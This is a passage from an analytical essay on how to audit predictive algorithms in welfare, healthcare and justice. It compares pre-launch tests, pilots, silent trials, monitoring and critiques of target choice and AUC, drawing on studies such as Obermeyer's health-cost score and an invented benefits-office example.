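
The model does better than the rule on the vendor's measure, with 30% of its flags correct against 20% for the rule, and it sends fewer honest people for a check. But it tends to flag people with several short-term jobs, who have to get a letter from each employer, whereas self-employed people usually have their accounts to hand. Claims that honest people abandon after a check rise from 0.8% to 2.1% of all claims. Allowing for chance, the true increase is probably between 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

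Before the pilot, the office agreed to stop using the model if this share rose by more than half a point, so it stops. It could instead keep the model, have its own staff phone the employers, and run the comparison again. An auditor examining the model before launch might have guessed that some people would give up, but could not have known that the number would more than double.

The half-point limit is a judgement about how much hardship the county will accept in exchange for the money it saves. Auditors can't derive it from the data, but they can ask people how they would make such trade-offs. Narayanan cites a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so bad that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing risk tool can identify defendants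 dangerous enough to justify detention.

### Raji's part in both approaches

Inioluwa Deborah Raji helped write leading papers for both approaches. She was the first author of the 2020 paper on internal audits and is a joint lead author, with Liu and Zhou, of the 2025 paper on intervention.

In 2020, Raji and colleagues proposed that a company's own employees check a product against the company's own principles before launch. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that debates about ethics tend to overlook whether a system benefits anyone. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) extended the point to systems that produce text and images. It called for measures that apply to real-world performance, using safety testing in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals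 as a guide. In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm*, Raji defined AI auditing as the independent evaluation of systems already deployed.

Over those six years, Raji's emphasis moved from the company's principles to the system's results, and from employees to independent auditors. The earlier and later positions still overlap. The 2020 paper already presented internal audits as a complement to outside ones. The 2025 paper still lists internal testing before launch as one way to set standards for a system, and in the 2026 abstract, pilots, incident reports and simulations of working routines "supplement" benchmarks.

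*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 deployments of generative AI in education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which impressive benchmark results did not lead to practical benefits. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do after using a system over time. For example, a student might produce better essays while using a chatbot without learning anything about writing. The 28 cases show that systems can do well on benchmarks without delivering practical benefits, but not how often this happens.

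### The objection from exposure

The main objection to outcome audits, which Raji and colleagues raised in 2020, is that a system has to affect people before anyone can learn what it does to them.

Idaho used an automated system to set the support that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The system cut benefits by 20% to 30% without explanation. The claimants' lawyers brought a class action and had experts reverse-engineer the system. The experts found that many of its decisions were essentially arbitrary. Liu and colleagues use the case to argue for regular monitoring, so that poor families don't have to spend years in court to get a system examined. But the case supports pre-deployment audits at least as well. The state had developed one of the system's two assessments in-house without validating it, and a basic test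 might have spared people the cuts.

Advocates of outcome audits reply that a pilot with a rule for stopping early limits how many people a bad system can affect, and for how long. In the invented benefits office, about 130 more people lost benefits in the pilot than would have under the old rule. If the county handles 200,000 claims a year, switching every office to the model at once would have caused about 2,600 more people to lose benefits in the first year. Refusing to experiment also leaves people at risk, because the old rule drove honest claimants away too. Researchers can sometimes estimate a system's effects from records of past decisions before anyone uses it, but only by making strong assumptions about why officials decided as they did.

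This is a good answer for harms that are common, appear quickly and can be put right. The county can find the 130 people and pay them what it owes. But a pilot with a few thousand participants would probably miss a harm that affects one person in 100,000. A pilot can also make a system look better than it will be at full scale. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health programme that did well in its pilot but failed in a larger trial because the charity running it had too few staff to reach so many patients in time. They also accept that some interventions may be unethical to try on anyone, and that researchers don't yet have good rules for stopping trials early in settings such as courts and welfare offices.

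## Two views that reject the choice

The two kinds of audit can be combined, since a pilot with a stopping rule tests a model and measures its effects at the same time. Many medical researchers want institutions to do both in a fixed order, collecting evidence in stages as they would for a new drug. Other critics think the main question is whether the system should exist at all, and that neither audit addresses it.

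### Evidence in stages

A drug company tests a new drug in the laboratory, then on a few people for safety, then on many people for benefit. Doctors keep reporting side effects after it goes on sale. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) proposed similar phases for medical AI in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, and later proposals mostly follow the same broad sequence. The table draws partly on *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 18 studies and set out what each type of study can support.

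| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | How well the model predicts past cases | Whether it works on live data | It meets pass marks fixed in advance, for each main group as well as overall |
| Silent running | How well it predicts new cases in the place that will use it | How staff will respond to it | Performance holds up, and the data arrive in time to act on |
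| Limited pilot | Whether staff can use it, and any common, quick harms | Rare harms, or its effect if there is no comparison group | Staff use it as intended, and harms stay below the stopping limits |
| Randomised trial | Its average effect on people | Whether the effect will last or hold elsewhere | The benefit justifies the harm and the cost |
| Monitoring | Whether performance or outcomes are changing | Usually, why outcomes changed | Use continues only while results stay within set limits |

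Passing one stage qualifies a model only for the next. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) stresses that a successful silent run does not by itself justify live use. Before each step, a hospital should set acceptance criteria in writing, name the people responsible for the clinical and technical sides, have a way to switch back, and record unresolved risks. Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud model in similar stages and dropped it after the pilot.

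Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that pass marks should depend on the clinical risk of each use. For example, a tool that summarises a doctor's notes may invent or omit facts, while one that answers the public's questions about symptoms may fail to tell someone to go to hospital. They leave the clinicians and developers of each product to set the pass marks.

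### Silent running

In silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the finished model scores real cases as they come in, but staff don't see the scores. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in medical AI across 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that methods vary widely and clear guidelines are lacking.

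In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe testing a model they had trained on ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney. Some of these infants get better without treatment and others need surgery, and the model was meant to tell them apart. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out data. Between August and December 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients, whose doctors treated them as usual without seeing its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and at the chosen cut-off the model flagged every kidney.

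The new patients were younger than the old ones, so the researchers first gave the model each child's age and which kidney the image showed. That raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84.

By then they had tried several fixes on the same patients, so that figure no longer came from an independent test. They retrained the model on all the data so far and ran it silently on a second group, where the AUC was 0.92. It flagged 99% of the obstructed kidneys and 48% of the others. Only 75 of the 711 kidneys were obstructed, so about one flag in five was correct.

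A held-out test could not have found the fault, because the held-out images had the same format as the training images. But the silent trial could not show whether the model would achieve its main clinical aims, which were to spare infants invasive tests and speed up surgery for those who needed it. Testing that requires showing doctors the predictions.

An advantage of silent running over later monitoring is that the predictions can't change what happens to the patients, because nobody acts on them. Once a model is live, a useful warning may prevent the event it predicted and then look like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which this effect made successful models appear to get worse.

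*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that language models in high-risk uses first run in shadow deployment, where their output is recorded but not acted on. Shadow deployment suits a tool that summarises documents better than a chatbot, because what a user types next depends on the chatbot's last reply.

### Trials and the return to earlier stages

A randomised trial needs many more cases as the harm it measures gets rarer. Suppose the invented benefits office wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.8% to 1.3% in the share of honest claims abandoned after a check. It needs about 6,500 claims in each group. For a harm one-tenth as common, rising from 0.08% to 0.13%, it needs about 66,000 in each group, which would take every claim the county receives for eight months.

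Models also change faster than drugs. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a trial typically takes at least a year, and the hospital may have replaced the tested version by then. They suggest trials that can add new versions as extra groups and drop old ones. They also want hospitals to track both the model's performance and patients' outcomes after launch, and to decide in advance which signals should lead to a new trial.

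Fosset and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three months after launch, its calibration worsens for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group and finds that a change in working routines has altered when data reach the model. Engineers recalibrate it and run it silently for seven days before restoring the alerts. If the drift had threatened patients' outcomes, Fosset and colleagues would want a trial of the corrected model. After a major failure, or a change in how doctors define the disease, they would stop using the model until a full trial showed that it still helped.

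### Auditing as a watch for broken limits

Vadlamani and colleagues give this kind of monitoring a statistical form. In their approach, the auditor continuously assesses whether a system is breaking a stated constraint, using only noisy and incomplete evidence. Let θ be the quantity being monitored, such as the share of honest claims abandoned after a check, and let c be its limit. The auditor keeps estimating the probability that θ is above c and steps in once that probability passes an agreed level.

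The county benefits office handles about 3,850 claims a week. At a limit of 1.3%, it would expect 50 honest claimants to give up in a week, but chance alone would typically move that number by about seven, so a week with 60 could reflect a real problem or chance. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time has a 93% chance of at least one over a year. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods designed for repeated checks, which control the error rate over the whole period.

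The better statistics still need good data. Someone would have to keep re-examining abandoned claims, as the auditors did in the pilot. Once every claim goes through the model, the office no longer has a comparison group.

Someone also has to choose the constraint. Some are already written down, such as the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. But when researchers applied one auditing tool to the COMPAS dispute, they confirmed both ProPublica's claim and the developer's, because the two sides defined fairness differently. Vadlamani and colleagues accept that trusted definitions are scarce, especially for safety.

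### CIRCLE

*CIRCLE*, by Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026), is partly an attempt to supply those definitions. Its six stages are Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses.

They illustrate it with a chatbot for schools. First, evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and local people what worries them, and hear that teachers and students may rely on the chatbot too much. Second, the evaluators choose an observable measure of over-reliance, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what the class is supposed to learn. Third, they run a trial with teachers of varied experience from several schools, and can include people who don't use AI. They compare what the teachers did with students' quiz results and the chatbot's transcripts. They report the findings in plain language to those who must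 decide, and keep watching for changes in classrooms, schools and the district.

This is a better way to find a constraint than starting with whatever data the vendor has. But the classroom is only an illustration, so it doesn't show that the method leads to better decisions. Schwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that this work is slower and more expensive than automated tests, and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

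### Where scarce money should go

That admission points to the main weakness of the staged approach. Advice to audit at every stage is little help to an institution that can afford only some of the audits, and lawmakers still have to decide at which stage a regulator can block a model.

Without such a decision, evaluation tends to stay incomplete, as it has for AI medical devices. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, and researchers could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial. A drug company generally can't sell a new drug until trials have shown a benefit. Advocates of staged evidence for AI have borrowed this sequence from medicines, but AI mostly lacks the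 legal barrier that makes drug companies complete it.

Fosset and colleagues suggest that a low-risk model that has done well in outside tests could skip trials and go straight from workflow testing to monitoring, while new or high-risk models would need trials first. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a paper on software that identifies structures during gallbladder surgery, proposes requiring stronger evidence the closer a model's output comes to an irreversible act.

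Both rules are sensible, but someone has to judge the risk before most of the evidence exists. The county might well have called its benefits model low-risk, since it was used only to request documents from people. Silent running looks like the best early use of a small budget, because in Toronto it exposed a complete failure without putting any patient at risk.

### Whether the system should exist

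Suppose a state abolishes its minimum driving age. Any teenager who passes a driving test can get a licence if a model rates them as unlikely to crash in the next year. Accidents and deaths fall at first, so an early outcome audit might well favour the scheme. But families can't tell in advance when a child will qualify, and a teenager who is turned down can't find out why. Some families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores.

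The example comes from Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), who think many real systems are no better. *Against Predictive Optimization* criticises systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. A college would be using such a system if it admitted applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not if it applied a fixed test-score threshold or trained a model to imitate its admissions officers.

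They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight to study closely. The eight inform decisions about pre-trial release, child-abuse investigations, hiring, support for students, loans, welfare checks on people at risk of suicide, extra medical care and life insurance. Wang and colleagues then checked each against seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
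- The recorded target may differ from the real goal.
- The people a model scores may differ from those it learned from.
- Individual futures are hard to predict.
- Technical fixes can't remove the causes of unequal results between groups.
- Proper appeals use up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found at least some evidence for every objection in every case. Because the objections come from the way developers build such systems, the researchers expect new systems to have the same flaws. The public has accepted these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system that can't deliver them doesn't meet a minimum condition for legitimacy. At present, campaigners have to prove harm one system at a time. Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system should instead be presumed illegitimate until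 its developer justifies it, and they provide 27 questions for the developer to answer.

The evidence that every objection applies in every case was partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and case, including all seven for life insurance. Wang and colleagues plausibly blame this partly on secretive developers, but missing information doesn't show that a flaw exists. They also chose the eight cases for their importance and available documentation, so the results may not hold for the other 39 applications. Their argument for shifting the burden of proof is stronger where it rests on power. A defendant can't choose a different court, whereas someone who gets a poorly targeted holiday advertisement loses almost nothing. They accept that a travel agency's model needs far less justification than one that helps to put people in jail.

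Institutions can refuse a system at this stage. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have ranked patients by how many years of life a transplant would add. It would have favored people whose kidneys failed young, giving patients less reason to look after their kidneys. The proposal failed partly for that reason and partly because the score's AUC was only 0.68.

### Legitimacy and appeal

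Audits can make it harder to refuse a system. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a post on the ICLR machine learning conference's blog site, argues that audits deliver "legitimacy without justice". A company hires the auditor, who then has a reason to choose measures the company will pass. The company cites the report when anyone complains, and usually nothing forces it to fix what the auditor found. The post gives no figures for how often this happens. Gender Shades, an outside audit, did lead to repairs, but the post criticizes audits that companies pay for.

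A post in ICLR Blogposts proposes that auditors check people's rights instead: whether people know that an algorithm is involved, can understand and challenge its decisions, can get a remedy, and have a say in whether anyone uses it. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, by Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), raises similar concerns through four questions for existing audits: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gets the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

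In the benefits office, asking the third question would reveal the hours claimants spend collecting letters from employers, which the county's accounts leave out. Ragnedda and Ruiu expect the objection that auditors should not make policy, and they agree with it. They argue that choosing what a system should predict is already a policy decision, so an auditor should record who made it and leave the choice to legislators, courts and the people affected.

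Part of this work fits within the two ordinary kinds of audit. An outcome audit can measure the burden on claimants, and the scoping stage of an internal audit can examine who set the goal. The right to contest a decision is harder to fit, because a person can be entitled to reasons and a hearing even when the system is correct on average.

Appeals also cost money. Wang and colleagues argue that to appeal a decision, a person needs an explanation of it, access to the data behind it, and someone with the power to correct it. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to offer enough of this. Errors in criminal records had led to wrong COMPAS scores, but defendants could not correct the information COMPAS used. A technical fault distorted some risk scores in the child-welfare system of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and the families under investigation had no way of knowing. In the Dutch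 welfare scandal, the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of whom had no way to correct the false data behind the accusations.

An auditor can test an appeals process by following a sample of cases and recording how long each takes and how many decisions change. The auditor can conclude little from a low number of appeals, since people who don't know that a model scored them won't appeal. Full explanations of a score can show people how to game it.

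### The process being replaced

Wang and colleagues accept much of the objection that human decisions need justifying too. They grant that human judgement can be inconsistent, biased and expensive, and that officials rarely test whether their rules work. They also allow that a flawed predictive system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm. They add that officials could test their rules, and that simple scoring formulas often do about as well as machine learning and are easier to understand. They also suggest lotteries among qualified applicants where nobody can predict well who will succeed.

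Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that moving hip and knee operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations on people who would die within a year, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived longer. Wang and colleagues object that for each futile operation avoided, nearly four people would wait because of a wrong prediction. How much this counts against the proposal depends on what it is compared with. The reallocated operations would go to other patients, who go without surgery under the present system, and nobody has had to justify making them wait.

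A presumption against new systems can therefore protect a bad old one, such as a rule that already drives honest claimants away. Ragnedda and Ruiu partly avoid this problem because their first question includes what would happen without automation. The presumption is easiest to defend where the old process gives people reasons and a hearing that the model would take away, and much weaker where officials already decide in private by untested rules.

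## Whether accuracy measures what people care about

An institution has to decide what counts as a good result before it can judge whether a model improves on the process it would replace, and its records rarely measure that result directly. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show only who the police arrested. Auditors therefore score a model against a target variable, the recorded quantity that developers trained it to predict. If the target is a poor stand-in for the goal, a test against that target can't reveal the problem.

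### The gap between target and goal

Let Y be the quantity an institution cares about and Z the quantity it records. A held-out test measures how closely the model's scores match Z. If Z understates Y for one group of people, a model that predicts Z perfectly will understate Y for that group by the same amount and still get a perfect test score. Liu and colleagues call this label bias, because a "label" is the recorded answer a model learns from. Adding more held-out cases doesn't help, because their labels contain the same error.

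The goals and targets below come from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives one way in which each pair can come apart.

| System | Goal | Recorded target | How they can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Pre-trial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Police watch some areas more closely than others |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement, or several referrals, within two years | People report some families more readily than others |
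| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | An assessment that the user is at high risk | The assessment may itself be wrong |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Some sick people get little care |

British welfare officials wanted to find fraudulent claims, but fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish. They had their algorithm predict inaccurate claims instead, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud (Coston, 2026, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*). Investigators later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, defined by age, disability and other characteristics. Hiring tools can be worse, because their vendors may never have checked the scores against anyone's job performance.

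### A health score that predicted cost

The best evidence on this problem comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examines the last system in the table. American health systems use risk scores like this one to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. It asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th.

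Outsiders rarely get to see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had one algorithm's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' medical records. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. If R is the score and H is health, an unbiased score would satisfy E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white].

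Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

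The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem was that it predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other barriers, such as transport, jobs and childcare, as well as discrimination by doctors and patients' mistrust of them.

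Black and white patients with the same score from the algorithm went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration by race against the official target, cost, would have passed the algorithm. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost when it evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one. But because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, the researchers write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

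They then trained three models of their own that differed only in their target, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
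| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer who compared these models on how well they predict cost would choose the first, which finds the least illness. Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the group. That share is still far below the 46.5% in the simulation, at least partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

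The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer switched to a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' discretion had done much less to reduce the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

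This study supports both sides of the argument over auditing. The algorithm was already in use, and it would have passed a test against its own target. But the researchers measured how ill patients were, not whether the score made anyone's health worse. They audited the model against a better target, which a hospital with the same records could have done before adopting it. Their measures of health may also understate the gap, because doctors can record illnesses only in patients they see, and people with poor access to care may be sicker than their files suggest.

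The industry has been slow to change how it judges models. In October 2025, Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* reported that AI models were better than older methods because they found 41% of high-cost patients instead of 29%.

### A target chosen because it was predictable

Cost was at least a defensible target, since care management programmes exist partly to save money. The choice of target was harder to defend in the Latin American child-welfare system that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe. The government wanted to find children whose rights were at risk. Of five candidate targets, the developers chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. They did so because the model could predict it most accurately, even though this moved the system away from what the government meant by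 risk.

Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme. There may be no place for them, a judge may decide against it, or the agency may never hear of the case. The model therefore sends caseworkers to the children who most resemble those who entered a programme in the past.

The auditors wanted caseworkers to see the model's 73% detection rate instead of its AUC of 0.94. That would be an improvement, but both figures measure only how well the model predicts separations. If the model gives a low score to an abused child whom the state never noticed, that counts as a correct prediction.

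The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but the model still gave indigenous children about 28% higher predicted risk than other children. Other variables can carry much of the same information, and predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. Omitting indigenous status made the disparity harder to monitor, so the auditors recommended recording that status for evaluation only.

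That ratio compares the model's predictions for each group and doesn't show how often they were wrong. Indigenous children may face more danger, or the state may be quicker to intervene in their families. Testing the model against past separations can't distinguish between these explanations, because either would make the prediction come true. Missing records can also make scores too low. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom lack the identity number needed to link them to official data.

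The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard could describe it only if they didn't name the country.

### What the AUC leaves out

The way an institution summarises accuracy can mislead it even when the model's target is sound. In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) object to government agencies using AUC, a single summary number, to choose and defend risk scores.

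To calculate the AUC, an analyst moves the cut-off from the strictest setting to the loosest and, at each setting, plots the share of true cases that the model flags against the share of other cases that it flags. The AUC is the area under the resulting curve, so it averages performance over every possible cut-off. The child-welfare system flags only about 4.8% of the children whom the state will not separate. The other 95% of the graph's width covers looser cut-offs that the agency doesn't use but that still count towards the 0.94.

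Two models can therefore have the same AUC and give very different results in practice. Suppose two models rank the same ten families, four of whom need help.

| Rank by risk score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: needs help? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model B: needs help? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

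Suppose two models rank ten families by how likely they are to need help, and four of the families do need it. There are 24 ways to pair a family that needs help with one that doesn't. Each model ranks the family that needs help higher in 16 of those pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.67. If the office can visit only the top two families on a list, it reaches two that need help using Model A and none using Model B. If it can visit six, it still reaches only two using Model A, but all four using Model B. The office can't choose between the models until it knows how many visits it can make.

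It also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is. If C(FN) is the harm of missing a family in need and C(FP) the harm of an unnecessary visit, the total harm at cut-off t is

C(FN) × false negatives at t + C(FP) × false positives at t.

Every cut-off implies a view of how harmful false alarms and missed cases are, but the AUC includes neither harm. It also does not account for the base rate, so the child-welfare model could reach 0.94 even though most of its alerts would be wrong. When true cases are scarce, an AUC estimated from a small sample is also unreliable.

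The US Justice Department's PATTERN tool estimates whether federal prisoners will reoffend, and its scores affect who can earn credits towards early release. Its developers called it "15% more predictive" than rival tools because its AUCs were roughly 15% higher than the rivals' average. A 2020 report called it racially neutral because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. But that shows only that the tool ranks people about equally well within each group, and a score of 30 could still mean a much higher risk for one group than for another. Of the men a later version would have labelled high-risk for violence, only 35% were rearrested or returned to custody during the follow-up period. The department now concedes that the AUC doesn't show how accurate the high-risk label is, but still uses it to defend the tool.

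Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' argument is weaker where they infer a tool's likely error rate from its AUC. Their calculation assumes that all misclassifications are equally probable, but real models tend to make more mistakes on borderline cases. Their main point doesn't depend on this calculation. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical models group by group, cites research on chest X-ray software that missed diagnoses most often in patients who belonged to more than one minority group, even when the overall AUC was above 0.90.

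### Better tests before launch

Someone who favours pre-deployment audits can accept nearly all of this. An auditor can easily fix the faults of the AUC before launch by setting the cut-off the office will use and reporting, for each group, how many true cases the model finds and how many of its alerts are correct. The target is a harder problem, but Obermeyer and colleagues showed that existing records can expose a bad target.

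*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before deployment, makes that idea a routine check. The auditor compares the model's ranking of patients with a second measure of clinical need, which must not depend on the training target or the data behind it. A clinician must be able to defend this measure as one of need, not of how much care people use. The correlation between the model's ranking and this measure must be 0.70 or higher, where 1 means an identical order.

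If no available measure qualifies, *RISED* treats the check as informative only and tells the hospital to obtain a better measure. A model can therefore go ahead without passing the check that would have mattered most in the cost case. A high correlation isn't conclusive either, because the overall figure may barely change if a minority of patients all rank somewhat too low. The auditor would still have to compare the health of different groups at the same score.

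Coston's test is meant for cases where nobody can observe the goal. It borrows discriminant validity from psychology, where a depression questionnaire shouldn't measure anxiety better than it measures depression. The auditor names one or more acceptable targets, such as grades, and an impermissible one, such as race, then tests whether the model predicts the acceptable targets better.

The auditor first recalibrates the model's scores separately for each target to get the best available probabilities. The auditor then calculates a penalty for every person and target, usually the log loss. If the model gave probability p to what actually happened, the penalty is −ln(p), so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. With one acceptable target, the auditor tests whether the penalty for the impermissible target is reliably larger. With several, the auditor ranks the penalties for each person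 and tests whether the impermissible target tends to have the largest. The model passes only if the data give strong evidence in its favour. A failure is inconclusive, since the sample may just be too small.

Coston tried this on a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will earn above-median grades in their first year. The model passed for gender but not for race, which was the best-predicted of the four targets for 91% of students. A version trained to remove racial information didn't pass either. A second trial did not show that COMPAS scores predicted re-arrest better than they predicted being under 25. The result for race also fell just short, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025.

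However, one of Coston's additional checks suggests that the test partly measures base rates. The check used high family income as the impermissible target. Only about 8% of the students were in the high-income group, and the law school model's AUC for predicting high income was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Yet the test found that the model predicted income better than grades for 92% of students.

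A score with no information would do the same. After recalibration, it would give every student an 8% chance of high income and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For the 92% of students without high incomes, the penalty on income would be −ln(0.92), or 0.08, and the penalty on grades would be −ln(0.5), or 0.69. Coston says that recalibration prevents differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but here they distort it even after recalibration.

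The race result has the same weakness, because 93% of the students in the data were white. AUC is the better guide here because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the concern about race still holds, although the dataset is missing records for some students, particularly non-white ones. Little of the concern about income remains. An auditor could fix the test by measuring, for each target separately, how much the model improves on a guess from the base rate alone.

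The repaired test would probably still have missed the fault in the health score, which was that it predicted cost. The score barely separated Black from white patients, whose average percentiles were 52 and 50, so it was not a proxy for race. To catch the fault, the auditor would have to name cost as the impermissible target and have some measure of health as the acceptable one. With that measure, the auditor could just as easily make the direct comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues made. Coston states that passing the test does not make a model valid. A model could predict re-arrest far better than it predicts race or age, and re-arrest could still be a poor measure of crime.

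### What would settle it

The dispute is partly about how often auditors can find a good independent measure of the goal before launch. Researchers could test this by giving auditors pre-launch data from systems whose targets later proved faulty, mixed with data from sound ones, and counting how many faults they catch. Results from medicine may not carry over to child protection, because hospitals have blood tests and diagnoses, while child-protection agencies have nothing comparable for abuse that nobody reported.

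Even the model that most accurately predicts a better target may not help people most. Obermeyer and colleagues assumed, as health systems do, that the sickest patients gain most from extra care. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) addresses that assumption among people on Medicaid in Washington state. It examines whether outreach reduces acute care more when it goes to the people a model predicts will benefit most or to those at highest risk of needing acute care.

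That study is close to the right experiment, but it's a cohort study, not a randomised trial, and counting hospital visits has some of the same problems as measuring cost: people may go to hospital less because they are healthier or because they can't get there. A more decisive trial would randomly assign clinics to select patients by cost, illness or expected benefit, then measure blood pressure and blood sugar in everyone eligible, including those who never came in for care. If the model that best matched need before launch also produced the largest gains in health, hospitals could rely much more on tests done before launch.

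## Whether better prediction leads to better outcomes

Even if a hospital's model accurately predicts a well-chosen target, it helps patients only when someone acts on its predictions. Its effect then depends on which patients' treatment changes and how much the change helps or harms them.

### The formula for a model's effect

As before, X is what an institution has on record about a person. Let p₀(X) be the chance that someone with that record receives an action, such as a place on a training course, without the model, and let p₁(X) be the chance with it. Let e(X) be the average benefit of the action to people with that record. The model's average effect is

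E[(p₁(X) − p₀(X)) × e(X)].

The model's effect on outcomes is the change in each person's chance of receiving the action, multiplied by what the action does for that person, averaged over everyone. Accuracy matters only because a more accurate model may change who gets the action. If the same people get the action as before, the effect is zero, however accurate the model is.

The formula assumes that the model affects people only through the action, so it leaves out effects such as the distress of being labelled high-risk. It also assumes that, among people with identical records, staff don't pick out those who would benefit most.

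The jobseekers Ana and Ben show how a perfect forecast can do harm. The training course would cut Ana's chance of long-term unemployment by 2 percentage points and Ben's by 30, but there is only one place. Suppose the employment office used to toss a coin for it and now gives it to Ana because her risk is higher. Her chance of getting the place rises from 50% to 100%, and Ben's falls from 50% to zero. This raises their average chance of long-term unemployment by (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 2) / 2 = 7 percentage points.

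### Accurate and harmful

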